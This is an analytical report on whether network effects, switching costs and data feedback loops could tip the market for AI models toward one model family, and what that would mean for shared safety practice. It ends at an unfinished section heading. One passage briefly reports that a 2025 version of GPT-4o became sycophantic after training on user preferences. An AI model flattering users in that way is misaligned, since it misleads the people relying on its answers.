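# Network effects, tipping and lock-in among AI models, and what they mean for shared safety practice

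## Network effects, lock-in and the market for AI models

A product has a network effect, or network externality, when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Economists developed the idea for telephone systems in the 1970s and for computers and video recorders in the 1980s, and it later became a common explanation for the dominance of a few social media companies. Since about 2023, economists have been asking whether it also applies to large language models, the AI systems that write text and code on request. The best known are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

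Each of those names refers to a model family, meaning one developer's successive and differently sized models, which share data, methods and safety training. Does the theory of network effects give good reason to expect one family to take most of the market? If one did, would safety practice become uniform? Safety practice means what developers and the companies that deploy their models do to find and limit harm: testing, thresholds, safeguards, monitoring and incident reporting.

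### Direct and indirect network effects

The telephone is the standard example of a direct network effect. A telephone that reaches nobody is useless, and every household that joins gives the existing subscribers one more person to call.

The owner of a games console may never play with another owner, but still benefits when the console sells well, because studios make more games for consoles that many people own. Economists call this an indirect network effect because the benefit comes through complements, here games, that other firms make for the product.

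Katz and Shapiro described both kinds in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) and gave a simple model of them. A buyer is willing to pay *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product, where *r* is what the product would be worth to that buyer without a network, and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network that the buyer expects to have *y* users. The value of *r* varies from person to person. TheQuantity *v*(*y*) rises with *y*, but by less and less, so one more user adds almost nothing to a very large network.

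People in the model choose before they know what everyone else will choose, so their expectations affect the outcome. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it then does dominate. With different expectations but the same costs and tastes, several firms can share the market.

Which users count towards *y* depends on whether their products work together. Katz and Shapiro note that the owner of a stereo record player has no reason to care how many people own the same brand, since every brand plays the same records. Buyers of quadraphonic (four-channel) players did have to care how many others chose the same technology, because a disc for one technology would not play on another. Products that can share a network, as stereo players do, are compatible, and compatibility can give everyone the benefits of a large network without a large firm.

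### Critical mass, tipping and lock-in

New networks are hard to start. Suppose a telephone line costs $8 a month in a village of 101 people, and each person values a line at 20 cents a month for every other subscriber. A line is worth its price when there are 40 other subscribers. If only 30 people have joined, each can call 29 others, so the line is worth $5.80 to them and they have reason to cancel. If 60 have joined, a line is worth $12 to anyone who doesn't have one, so the rest sign up and the network grows to include the whole village. At $8 a month, the network is therefore stable both when it is empty and when everyone has joined.

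The 40 or so subscribers in between are the critical mass, the number of users above which adoption sustains itself and below which it falls back. *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* (Rohlfs, 1974) showed that such a service typically has several equilibria at any one price, meaning sets of users that nobody would gain by joining or leaving. *Critical Mass and Tariff Structure in Electronic Communications Markets* (Oren and Smith, 1981) modelled how large the critical mass has to be and how far the network eventually expands.

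When two or more incompatible networks compete, network effects can move the market to one of them. This is called tipping, and it happens once one supplier's lead becomes self-reinforcing. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the field, describes a typical course in which competition is unstable at first and a good offer or a random event can swing it, but later the market tips and becomes hard to enter.

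Many markets with network effects never tip, and the conditions for tipping are fairly demanding. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, note that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube all coexist with Facebook despite its enormous user base. A large network also doesn't guarantee survival, since MySpace had one and still lost out to Facebook.

A switching cost is what a user loses or must spend to move from one supplier to another. It can be new equipment, the time it takes to learn a new system, or the trouble of building a relationship with a new supplier. It can also be purely psychological. Farrell and Klemperer cite Shum's 2004 analysis of breakfast cereal purchases, in which households behaved as though changing brand cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the cereals.

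Switching costs and network effects both discourage customers from leaving a product, but switching costs arise from a customer's own earlier purchases, while network effects arise from other customers' choices. A company that has built its software around one AI model can switch on its own if it is willing to pay for the rebuilding. Someone who leaves a messaging service may pay nothing to switch, but they will have nobody to talk to on the new service unless their contacts use it too.

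Economists call the result in both cases lock-in. Users stay with a supplier even though a better or cheaper one exists, because leaving is difficult or expensive, or because it would only be worthwhile if others left too.

Many customers multi-home, meaning they use two or more competing suppliers at once. For example, a programmer might pay for two coding assistants. Goldstein and Salib list easy multi-homing and low switching costs among the reasons an industry with strong network effects can still be highly competitive.

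### Network effects and economies of scale

People who expect AI to concentrate in a few hands often cite network effects and economies of scale together. The two work quite differently.

An industry has economies of scale when the average cost of a unit falls as output rises. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million, while answering one question with it costs very little. Spread over 10 million users, $100 million comes to $10 each, and over 200 million users, 50 cents each. The extreme case is a natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. If two firms would produce quantities Q₁ and Q₂, and C is the cost of production, then C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that can make all the ping pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, and if the two competed on price, neither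 would recover its construction cost.

None of this makes the ping pong balls better, so a buyer gains from other buyers only if the firm chooses to lower its price. With a network effect, the product itself improves as more people join, even if it costs just as much to supply.

A challenger facing economies of scale needs money and a market large enough to earn it back, so what matters is the size of the fixed cost relative to demand. For OpenAI, Goldstein and Salib compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5, plus roughly $5 billion for running the models, with expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. They conclude that training costs do not shut rivals out. The comparison is rough because it counts only one training run. The leading AI companies were also losing money overall, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mostly to spending on research and growth.

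A challenger facing a strong network effect, by contrast, can match the leader's quality and price and still lose because the users are already on the leader's network. Compatibility would solve this problem. If messages pass freely between a small service and a large one, their users belong to the same network. But compatibility does not make a model cheaper to train.

Discussions of AI often invoke a data feedback loop, in which more users produce more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib, like the antitrust scholars they are answering, treat this as the network effect that matters for AI. The economist Hal Varian objected to that label in 2019. He argued that the loop is learning by doing, a supply-side effect in which a firm gets better with experience, and that it takes deliberate investment. A company can have huge amounts of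 data and get no value from them if nobody there knows how to use them. A telephone network, by contrast, grows more useful with each subscriber even if the telephone company does nothing to improve it. Varian was Google's chief economist at the time and had a stake in the debate over whether data entrench large firms, but his point about investment holds regardless.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, avoid the dispute by listing four separate forces that helped earlier digital platforms dominate: economies of scale and scope (scope meaning that one product serves many uses), network effects, data feedback loops, and user inertia. They think ordinary network effects are much weaker for AI models than for platforms, since someone who uses ChatGPT gains little directly when another person joins. Separating the forces seems better, because the strength of the data loop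 depends on how developers improve their models and could change even if direct network effects stay weak.

### Layers of the market

The phrase "the AI market" is also too coarse, because customers buy AI in several forms, some much easier to leave than others. In *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay on how AI companies might make lasting profits, Narayanan and Kapur arrange these forms in layers.

The model itself is near the bottom. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic normally never receive these parameters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model. Meta's Llama models are an example, although Korinek and Vipra mention that Meta's licence excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Several developers of open-weight models, such as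 the Chinese company DeepSeek, have also been fast followers, matching the leading models some months later at much lower cost.

Most business software that uses a model reaches it through an application programming interface, or API. The program sends text to the model developer's computers and gets text back, and the program's owner pays by the amount of text. Narayanan and Kapur consider switching costs minimal for software that uses APIs, because routing tools already let one program work with many providers' models.

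Finished products, such as the chatbot ChatGPT or the coding agent Claude Code, are the layer above the API. (An agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, with some independence.) These products accumulate material specific to each customer, including past conversations, uploaded documents and working routines. Customers lose much of this if they switch products, but keep all of it if they switch only the underlying model.

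The top layer is the platform that coordinates agents across a whole organisation. Narayanan and Kapur give the example of Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. They regard it as perhaps the first release from a major AI company to function more like a digital worker than a tool. An agent that works with every team picks up knowledge that nobody has written down. Without a built-in way to move that knowledge elsewhere, they argue, the customer ends up with an employee it effectively cannot fire. They also call this layer the most speculative, and their argument is a forecast about products that are only starting to appear.

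The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, divides the risks similarly. It lists data feedback loops and scale economies for the model layer. For the layer of applications built on those models, it lists network effects, switching costs and lock-in, and describes a risk of tipping "in key use cases". Both works rely more on reasoning about market structure than on records of what customers did, but their agreement is a reason to assess dominance separately for each layer.

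The choice of layer even changes how concentrated the market looks. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly. For three firms with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the HHI is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, or 3,800 when the shares are in per cent. Three equal firms would give 0.33, and a split of 90%, 5% and 5% would give about 0.82.

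At the end of 2023, according to data that Korinek and Vipra present, OpenAI's own products accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft's for 30%. Counted as two sellers, they add 0.39² + 0.30², or about 0.24, to the index. But Microsoft's products also ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Counted as one model family, the two have 69% and add about 0.48, twice as much. The first count may be the right one for a question about prices, but the second is clearly right for a question about what happens when GPT-4 has a flaw.

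### Dominant products, similar models and common standards

One model family could win most of the market without AI systems behaving alike or everyone following the same safety practice. A dominant product, similar models and common standards can each occur without the others.

Models can be similar while no product dominates. Narayanan and Kapur observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier with models that behave and perform much like one another. Korinek and Vipra report that in late 2024, when users compared two answers to the same request, OpenAI's top-ranked model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's best. This is good evidence that a buyer could replace one with the other, but weaker evidence about safety, because models that users rate about equally may fail on different inputs. Correlated failure, the tendency of different models to go wrong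 on the same inputs, is what matters for safety. If it is strong, users spread over several suppliers can still form a monoculture, in which many people rely on the same or very similar systems and the failures coincide.

A product can also dominate a market without its users sharing any safety practice. If nearly every company ran the same open-weight model, each could still retrain it, add or remove safeguards, and test the result carefully or not at all.

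A market can have a common standard without a dominant product. Every brand of record player played the same discs, so buyers got the benefits of one large network while many manufacturers competed. Rival AI developers could similarly agree to run the same tests before each release.

The comparison has limits. A record player is worth more to its buyer if it takes standard discs, so its maker has a commercial motive to follow the standard. A shared safety test doesn't give the buyer a larger network, so any motive to adopt it has to come from elsewhere, such as regulation, liability or customer demand. Firms may also resist standards that do enlarge the network. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would leave society better off, because it shares their advantage with smaller rivals.

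## When a market with network effects tips to one supplier

Whether a market with network effects tips to one supplier depends on how strong those effects are compared with whatever keeps customers spread across suppliers, such as different tastes or the habit of using two suppliers. The theory makes this comparison fairly exact, but the historical evidence is patchier than the textbook examples suggest.

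### Critical mass and expectations

In the telephone village, everyone valued a line equally, but Rohlfs also worked through a case in which people's valuations differ. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) reprints and explains it. Suppose people's valuations of a service are spread evenly from 0 to 100 when everybody uses it, and each valuation shrinks in proportion when fewer people do. If a fraction *f* of the population subscribes, the least keen subscriber would value a full network at 100(1 − *f*), and so values the actual one at 100*f*(1 − *f*). At that price, the network neither grows nor shrinks.

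At a price of 16, *f* can be 0.2 or 0.8. A network that gets past 20% of the population keeps growing until it reaches 80%, but if it stalls before then, it shrinks to nothing. No network survives at a price above 25, even if everybody starts on it. At 26, for example, the 26% who value the service least leave at once. The service is then worth less to those who remain, so the share of the population subscribing drops from 74% to 65%, then to 60%, and eventually to zero.

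Rohlfs suggested that a seller could get a service past its critical mass by giving it away for a while to a carefully chosen group, or by charging a low introductory price that rises as the network grows. Either could be ruinously expensive, and in practice the seller wouldn't know beforehand whether the service was viable.

Rohlfs studied a single network. Katz and Shapiro modelled several competing firms and worked out when expectations alone can sustain a monopoly. If the firms' products are incompatible, there is always an equilibrium in which they all sell the same amount. There is also an equilibrium with only one active firm if *v*(*R*) ≥ *R*, where *R* is what the keenest buyer would pay for the product without any network, minus production costs. The model's units make *R* also the number of people who would pay more than the production cost without a network. So the benefit each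 user gets from a network of *R* users has to be at least *R*. In that equilibrium, a newcomer that nobody expects to attract users can't make a profit on even one sale.

A telephone easily meets this condition because it is useless if nobody else has one. The condition is harder to meet for a language model that writes good code, which would be very useful even to its only customer.

If all the products are compatible, Katz and Shapiro's model no longer has a monopoly outcome. In its only equilibrium, every firm has an equal share and total sales are higher than under any less compatible arrangement.

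### Chance and early leads

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance, rather than expectations, could determine which supplier wins. He starts with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone joins it, and offering a few drivers a small reward to switch would achieve nothing.

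In Arthur's model, people choose between two technologies, one person at a time and in random order. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B, but everyone also benefits from each earlier adopter of the technology they choose. Suppose the preference is worth 10 points and each earlier adopter adds 1. Early adopters follow their own tastes, so the lead moves back and forth at random. Once one technology is 11 adopters ahead, its larger base outweighs any preference for the other, and everyone chooses the leader from then on. With these numbers, a technology gains that lead after 121 adopters on average, and either one is equally likely to win.

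Arthur concluded that the winner may be the worse technology in the long run, even though every adopter chose sensibly. Complete knowledge of costs and tastes isn't enough to predict the winner, because the order in which adopters arrive matters. Once one technology has a large lead, a small tax or subsidy may no longer change the outcome. None of this happens if a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out. Leads then shrink and both technologies survive. The journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse.

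Two of Arthur's assumptions fit AI models badly. In his theory, nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, whereas an AI company that is falling behind can cut its price or fund a better model. His adopters also choose once and never reconsider, while many AI customers pay by the month or by the amount of text.

### A model with two suppliers

A simple model in which users can reconsider their choice shows how strong a network effect must be to tip a market. Each user chooses supplier A or B and gets a benefit of *q* + *a* × (share of users with that supplier) + a random personal taste, where *q* is the product's quality and *a* is the strength of the network effect. The random tastes follow the logit distribution, which economists often use to study demand, with a scale of 1. At that scale, a supplier with a quality lead of 1 would win 73% of users if there were no network effect.

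Let *s* be A's share and *d* its quality lead over B. The difference between the two suppliers' shares is 2*s* − 1, so A's share has to satisfy

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*d* + *a*(2*s* − 1)])).

If the products are equally good (*d* = 0), an even split always solves this equation, but it may not be stable. Suppose A's share rises slightly above half, by an amount *e*. The gap between the suppliers' shares is then 2*e*, which makes A more attractive by 2*ae*. Near an even split, A's share rises by about a quarter of any small gain in attractiveness, so it moves to about *ae*/2 above half. The lead shrinks if *a* is below 2 and grows if *a* is above 2.

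Suppose A starts with 55% of users. With *a* = 1, its share falls to 52.5% when users reconsider, then to 51.2%, and eventually returns to half. With *a* = 3, its share rises to 57%, 61%, 66%, 72% and 79%, and settles at about 93%. The other 7% like B enough to put up with its small network. If B had started with 55%, it would have ended up with about 93%.

Suppose that A has its 93% and B improves its product. With a quality lead of 0.4, B gets only 18% of the market. If the lead rises just above 0.415, A's share falls below 79% and doesn't stabilize until it reaches about 4%, which leaves B with nearly the whole market. Without network effects, a lead of 0.415 would have given B about 60% of users.

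| Strength of network effect (*a*) | Leader's share with equal quality | Quality lead a rival needs to displace the leader | Share that lead would win without network effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% (no tipping) | – | – |
| 2.5 | 86% | 0.16 | 54% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.415 | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.07 | 74% |

The leader's share of a tipped market is therefore a poor guide to how hard the leader is to displace. The quality lead needed to displace it is nearly seven times as large when its share is 98% as when its share is 86%. A leader that still has 82% may also be very close to losing almost all of its share.

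The threshold also depends on the number of suppliers. With three equally good suppliers, an even split is stable up to *a* = 3, but a market that starts very uneven can stay uneven once *a* reaches about 2.75.

### What makes tipping weaker or stronger

Suppose a fraction *m* of users multi-home, meaning they use both products. Everyone can reach these users through either supplier, so they add nothing to the gap between the networks. Only the remaining 1 − *m* choose between the suppliers, so the gap shrinks to (1 − *m*)(2*s* − 1), and the market tips only if *a*(1 − *m*) is above 2. With *a* = 3, it stops tipping once a third of users multi-home.

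Smaller amounts of multi-homing also reduce the quality lead that a rival needs. If 20% of users take both products, the market still tips at *a* = 3, with the other users splitting 83 to 17, but the required lead falls from 0.415 to 0.11.

Business customers of AI commonly use several suppliers, according to a survey of business leaders in *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025). But the model assumes that someone who multi-homes counts fully towards both networks. A company that sends 95% of its work to one supplier and keeps a backup account with another would count as multi-homing in many surveys, but it adds little to the second supplier's network.

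Varied tastes also make a market less likely to tip. Doubling the spread of the random tastes doubles the strength of network effect needed for tipping, from 2 to 4. If one model is clearly better for legal work and another for programming, and customers care about the difference, each can keep its customers despite a fairly strong network effect.

Compatibility works in much the same way as multi-homing. If A's users get a fraction *c* of the usual benefit from B's users, and the reverse, the gap between the networks shrinks by that fraction. Writing *t* for the spread of tastes, the condition for tipping becomes

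*a*(1 − *m*)(1 − *c*) / *t* > 2.

With *a* = 3 and *t* = 1, neither 20% multi-homing nor 20% compatibility prevents tipping on its own (3 × 0.8 = 2.4), but the two together do (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.92).

Katz and Shapiro distinguish two ways to achieve compatibility. One is a common standard, which any firm can veto by staying out, and the other is an adapter, which one firm can build alone. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's. The distinction matters because firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, and an adapter doesn't need their agreement. Farrell and Klemperer think firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and they favour policies that encourage compatibility.

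Farrell and Klemperer find that switching costs can help a small entrant but discourage larger-scale entry, because they deter firms from competing for each other's existing customers. Small entrants can benefit partly because a large firm with captive customers may prefer to charge those customers high prices, which leaves new customers for smaller rivals.

If prices stay the same, however, switching costs make tipping more likely. Suppose users in the two-supplier model reconsider their choice from time to time, their tastes change randomly in between, and switching costs them *k*. An even split is then stable only if *a* is below 1 + exp(−*k*). This threshold falls from 2 when switching is free to about 1.37 when *k* = 1. Changing tastes move users in both directions, which pulls the shares back towards half. Switching costs reduce that movement, so a lead can build up. A market whose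 network effect is too weak to tip it when switching is free could therefore tip if switching costs rose enough.

### Keyboards, consoles and social networks

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that this 1870s layout survived because typists learned the layout that offices owned, and offices bought the one that typists knew. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from switching to it covered the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work, yet hardly anyone switched. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued Arthur's 1983 paper, also presents QWERTY and the VHS video format as inferior products that took over their markets.

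The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in 1990. They argued that the Navy experiments had poor controls and that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the result, was probably involved in running them. In a 1956 US government test, typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard needed more than 25 days of retraining to regain their old speed, and then improved more slowly than typists who stayed with QWERTY and received extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also objected to calling an outcome a failure unless somebody could have corrected it at a reasonable cost.

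Their criticism badly weakens the claim that QWERTY is much worse than the alternative, so QWERTY is poor evidence that markets tip to bad products. It is still decent evidence that markets tip, because nearly everyone uses one layout and a typist has good reason to learn the layout found in every office.

It is also hard to tell from a single case how much of a winner's share came from network effects. A supplier with 93% of the market may just have a better product. In the two-supplier model, a quality lead of about 2.6 produces the same share with no network effect. Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta (2008), in *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects*, addressed this problem by estimating how concentrated a market would have been with weaker network effects.

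They studied the contest between the Sony PlayStation and the Nintendo 64 in the 1990s. They used data on sales, prices and the number of games to estimate how much buyers valued a larger choice of games and how that choice grew as more people owned each console. They then put the estimates into a model in which buyers can delay their purchase, and both buyers and manufacturers think ahead. They simulated the market 5,000 times for each version of the model and recorded the leading console's share of all consoles sold in the first 25 months.

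In one set of simulations, the two consoles were identical. When the taste for games was set to a quarter of its estimated strength, the leader's share averaged 50.2%, and the market was still split about evenly at half and three-quarters strength. At full strength, the leader's share jumped to 83.3%. This closely resembles the threshold in the simpler model, which uses the same kind of random tastes.

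In simulations that included the consoles' real differences, the leader's share was 55% to 59% when consumers' taste for games was weaker and 82.7% when it was at full strength. Dubé and colleagues put the increase due to network effects at 23 percentage points or more. Network effects also changed which console usually led. Nintendo's console was cheaper to make, at $122 compared with $147 for Sony's, and it led in every simulation with the weaker tastes. But Sony attracted more games for any given number of owners, and it led in 84% of simulations at full strength. Strong network effects also made the early price war fiercer, and manufacturers sold below cost to build up their base of owners.

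The result depends heavily on how patient the buyers are. The simulated market tipped when buyers discounted the future by a factor of 0.9 a month, so that enjoyment a year away counted about 28% as much as enjoyment today. At a factor of 0.8, it counted about 7% as much, and the market didn't tip. Dubé and colleagues assumed the 0.9 rather than estimating it. They also assumed that nobody buys both consoles, and they left out falling production costs and lasting differences in taste. They warn against reading the simulations as an explanation of what happened. The study is good evidence that network effects of a realistic size can tip a market, but the 23 points are specific to the model.

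Console buyers need to look ahead because they will own the console for years. Schmalensee points out that much of the theory after Rohlfs concerns such choices, in which buyers commit to a durable product or face switching costs. Many internet services require no commitment. In 2011, for example, Schmalensee had two video-calling programs on one computer and no reason to care which would become more popular.

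Facebook overtook MySpace even though MySpace was ahead first. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of Arthur's work, *W. Brian Arthur*, lists Facebook's victory as an example of a company that gets ahead and then locks in the market. Schmalensee attributes MySpace's defeat partly to how easily people could switch or use both services, and notes that factors besides network effects clearly mattered.

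Facebook also benefited from opening at one university after another, because students cared mainly about whether their fellow students were members. Rohlfs had shown that when a population is made up of separate groups, each group has its own critical mass. Facebook could therefore pass the critical mass at one university while MySpace was far larger nationally, and national market shares would not have shown this.

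A market can become concentrated even when customers can switch easily. Schmalensee's other example was smartphones. In 2011, Apple, Google, Microsoft and RIM (the maker of the BlackBerry) were competing for buyers who replaced their phones often. Microsoft and BlackBerry later gave up their phone operating systems, leaving two main ones. Phone buyers could change systems fairly easily, but app developers had little reason to write for a system with few users. Schmalensee was right that one purchase wouldn't decide the contest, but the market still became more concentrated.

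### What to measure for AI models

Asoni and colleagues examine whether AI meets three conditions that helped earlier internet companies dominate: network effects, data feedback loops and zero prices. Zero prices matter because a challenger can't undercut a free product. Asoni and colleagues argue that generative AI largely lacks this condition because the better models are expensive to run and companies charge for them. This argument is stronger for business customers than for the many people who use free chatbots. Three of the four authors work for a consultancy and have advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on competition cases about AI.

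The theory and the historical cases suggest a longer list. Each item can differ from one layer of the market to another.

| Condition | What to measure | What would favour tipping |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the network effect | How much more customers would pay for the same model if it had more users, or more tools that work with it | An effect that is large compared with differences in taste |
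| Variety of needs | Whether customers with different tasks prefer different models at the same price | Nearly everyone prefers the same model |
| Multi-homing | The share of customers who use several suppliers, and how they divide their work between them | Few do, or they send almost all their work to one |
| Compatibility | How many tools, instructions and stored data work unchanged with a rival's model | Few do |
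| Switching costs | The money and staff time that a move takes | A move costs more than a better model is worth |
| Commitment and expectations | The length of contracts, and whether buyers choose the supplier they expect to lead in future | Buyers commit for years and follow the expected winner |
| Room to undercut | Whether a challenger can offer a lower price | The leader's product is already free |
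| Quality leads | How far ahead a rival gets, and for how long | Leads are small, or end before customers have time to move |
| Groups of users | Shares within professions, companies and countries, as well as overall | One supplier leads in every group |

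## Which self-reinforcing loops operate in AI models

A market tips only if something makes a lead grow. People who expect one model family to dominate have proposed four loops that could do this. Users' data may improve the model, a popular model may attract more add-ons, a large developer can spread its costs over more customers, and a better model may speed up the research that produces its successor. Only the first two can be network effects, because the other two would work even if customers gained nothing from one another.

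### What users' data contribute

The argument for a data feedback loop predates ChatGPT. Narechania (2022) argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* that the first application in a market gets data from real customers before any competitor does, and that these data are more recent and more relevant than what a newcomer can find elsewhere.

A chatbot's feedback loop runs on data from conversations, plus any sign of whether an answer was useful. Hagiu's lecture *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (2024) lists some ways of collecting such signs: users can give a thumbs up or down, pick the better of two answers, or edit what the model wrote. The loop is stronger when ordinary use is informative in itself. For example, a click on a search result shows what the person was looking for, and Google can learn from it automatically. Hagiu considers such products rare. Most companies have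 to ask customers for feedback or pay people to interpret the data, so each round of learning costs money.

Korinek and Vipra accept that the loop exists for AI models but don't think user data are the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough.

Suppose a model gains one point of quality whenever its developer's stock of user data doubles. The leader has 100 million conversations and a challenger has 10 million. Another 10 million would raise the challenger's quality by one point but the leader's by only 0.14. The gap in quality stays the same if the leader collects ten times as many new conversations as the challenger, and narrows if it collects only five times as many. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans compares the challenger to a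 student from a badly funded school who catches up with the help of a keen study group.

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of learning from data. In across-user learning, a company pools what it learns from all its customers. If a coding assistant handles a common error better because thousands of programmers have run into it, even a new customer benefits, so this is a network effect. In within-user learning, the company learns from one customer's repeated use and only that customer benefits, for example when an assistant picks up the conventions of one firm's code. This creates a switching cost, because the customer would lose more by leaving the longer they use the assistant.

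User reviews, by contrast, create an ordinary network effect. Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) points out that more reviewers make TripAdvisor more useful even if the company learns nothing from their data.

Some of the most valuable business data probably produce only within-user learning, because AI companies offer businesses separate, customised models. In Hagiu's example, ChatGPT Enterprise gets better as one company's employees use it, but nothing it learns from them is passed to the general model. Regulators don't always distinguish within-user from across-user learning. In *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, Ribera Martínez (2026) criticises bans on combining data across services because they apply rules designed for older platforms to language models, where the two kinds of learning affect competition differently.

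Even across-user learning is easier to compete against than a telephone network. A telephone is worthless once everyone else has left the network, but a model that has learned from its users is just as good if they all leave. Customers can judge a model by its current quality, so a challenger with a better one can win them one at a time. Hagiu adds that it is easier to buy data than to acquire users, and that public data and open-source models give challengers other ways to catch up. The exception, which Hagiu considers rare, is a company with unique customer data. In an article for executives, described in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*, Hagiu and Wright call the belief in an unbeatable cycle of data and customers "usually wrong".

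### Training without user data

Goldstein and Salib think the loop is now much weaker because developers improve models through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a hard problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to the correct ones. The developer needs good problems, virtual environments where the model can work on them, and reliable rewards. Engineers can build all of these, so Goldstein and Salib call user data "to a first approximation, irrelevant".

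A comparison of two OpenAI models supports part of this argument. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that their capability scores were nevertheless 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't show where OpenAI got the problems it used for reinforcement learning. A developer could base such problems on customers' requests, in which case user data would still matter.

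OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in early 2026, so Goldstein and Salib's further claim that AI no longer improves mainly through larger-scale pretraining now looks premature. But developers get most pretraining text from sources other than their own customers, so pretraining's renewed importance does little to revive the user-data loop.

More user data can make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI explained why a version of GPT-4o had become sycophantic. Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign that too much training on users' preferences quickly makes models less useful. The episode is good evidence against training a model to win approval, but weaker evidence about training on other signals, such as whether the model's code ran correctly.

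### A threshold for the data loop

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model how strong the data loop would have to be to tip the market. A developer's stock of useful data, *D*, changes over time according to

*dD/dt* = *ηQ* − *μD*,

where *Q* is how much customers use the model, *η* is how much useful data the developer extracts from each unit of use, and *μ* is the rate at which old data lose their value. More data and more computing power make a better model, which then attracts a larger share of customers.

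Data lose value over time, which limits how far ahead a leader can get. Suppose they lose value at a rate of 10% a month. With steady use, the leader's stock levels off at ten months' worth of new data, and a challenger that attracted the same traffic would have half as much after about seven months. At a rate of 50% a month, the leader's stock levels off at two months' worth, and the challenger has half as much after about six weeks. Conversations with an old model may well lose value quickly, since a better model no longer makes the same mistakes.

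Zhang and Zhang simulated four developers, one of which started with 10% more data. When *η*/*μ* was below about 1.5, the advantage faded and the HHI settled at about 0.25, the value for four equal shares. Above 1.5, one developer took the whole market. The simulations assume that customers respond strongly to differences in quality and that a model's economic value rises more than proportionally with the resources put into it. Zhang and Zhang set *η*/*μ* to 1.2 in the baseline because that is below the threshold, and didn't estimate it from company data.

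The figure of 1.5 also doesn't follow from their algebra. Their condition for tipping is

(*ηQ*/*μD*) × *θ*(1 − 1/*N*) × *γ*(1 − *α*) > *δ*.

Here *θ* is customers' sensitivity to quality (2.5), *N* is the number of developers (4), *γ* measures returns to scale (1.3), *α* is computing power's share in production (0.35), and *δ* is a force that is supposed to pull the developers back together (0.6). In a steady state, new data exactly replace the data that have lost their value, so the first factor is always 1 and *η*/*μ* drops out. The left side comes to about 1.58, well above 0.6, so the market should tip even in the baseline, but in the simulation it stays evenly split.

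The model is still a useful illustration of how a data loop could tip a market, but its threshold of 1.5 has no clear meaning for a real company. Zhang and Zhang expect the market to cross that threshold as human feedback and synthetic data become more important. This is convincing for human feedback but not for synthetic data, which come from models rather than customers. Relying more on synthetic data should weaken the link between having many users and having a good model.

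### Could records of agents at work revive the loop?

The user data that Goldstein and Salib dismiss are mostly conversations, which rarely contain a result that a program can check. A coding agent's records are better suited to reinforcement learning because they contain a real task, the files and tools the agent could use, each step it took, and often a result, such as whether the tests passed or whether the customer's programmers kept the change.

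Narayanan and Kapur describe a possible loop in which developers train on customers' data, agents' working environments, records of agents' actions, and companies' private tests. They call the loop unrealised, and companies have so far been reluctant to allow such training. Narayanan and Kapur warn that just one customer in each sector, given a suitable incentive, might be enough to start it.

That could well be true, but it would limit the advantage of being large. If a model can learn most of what it would from a hundred hospitals' records by using just one hospital's, a small developer with one partner hospital is nearly as well placed as the market leader. The loop would favour the leader only if the hundredth hospital's records still improved the model a lot, perhaps because rare cases matter, or if the leader had exclusive rights to the records.

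Goldstein and Salib consider a similar possibility, in which a model learning to do an electrician's work watches by video and directs a person's hands. They ask whether that person would be a user or somebody the developer pays to teach the model. If developers pay for such teaching, any rival with enough money can buy it too, so the company with the most customers gains no particular advantage.

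Agent records are the most plausible way for the data loop to become strong again, but nobody has yet shown that they do this. Evidence of it would be contracts that let developers train on customers' records, followed by faster improvement on the kinds of work where a developer has the most customers.

### Complements and the GPT Store

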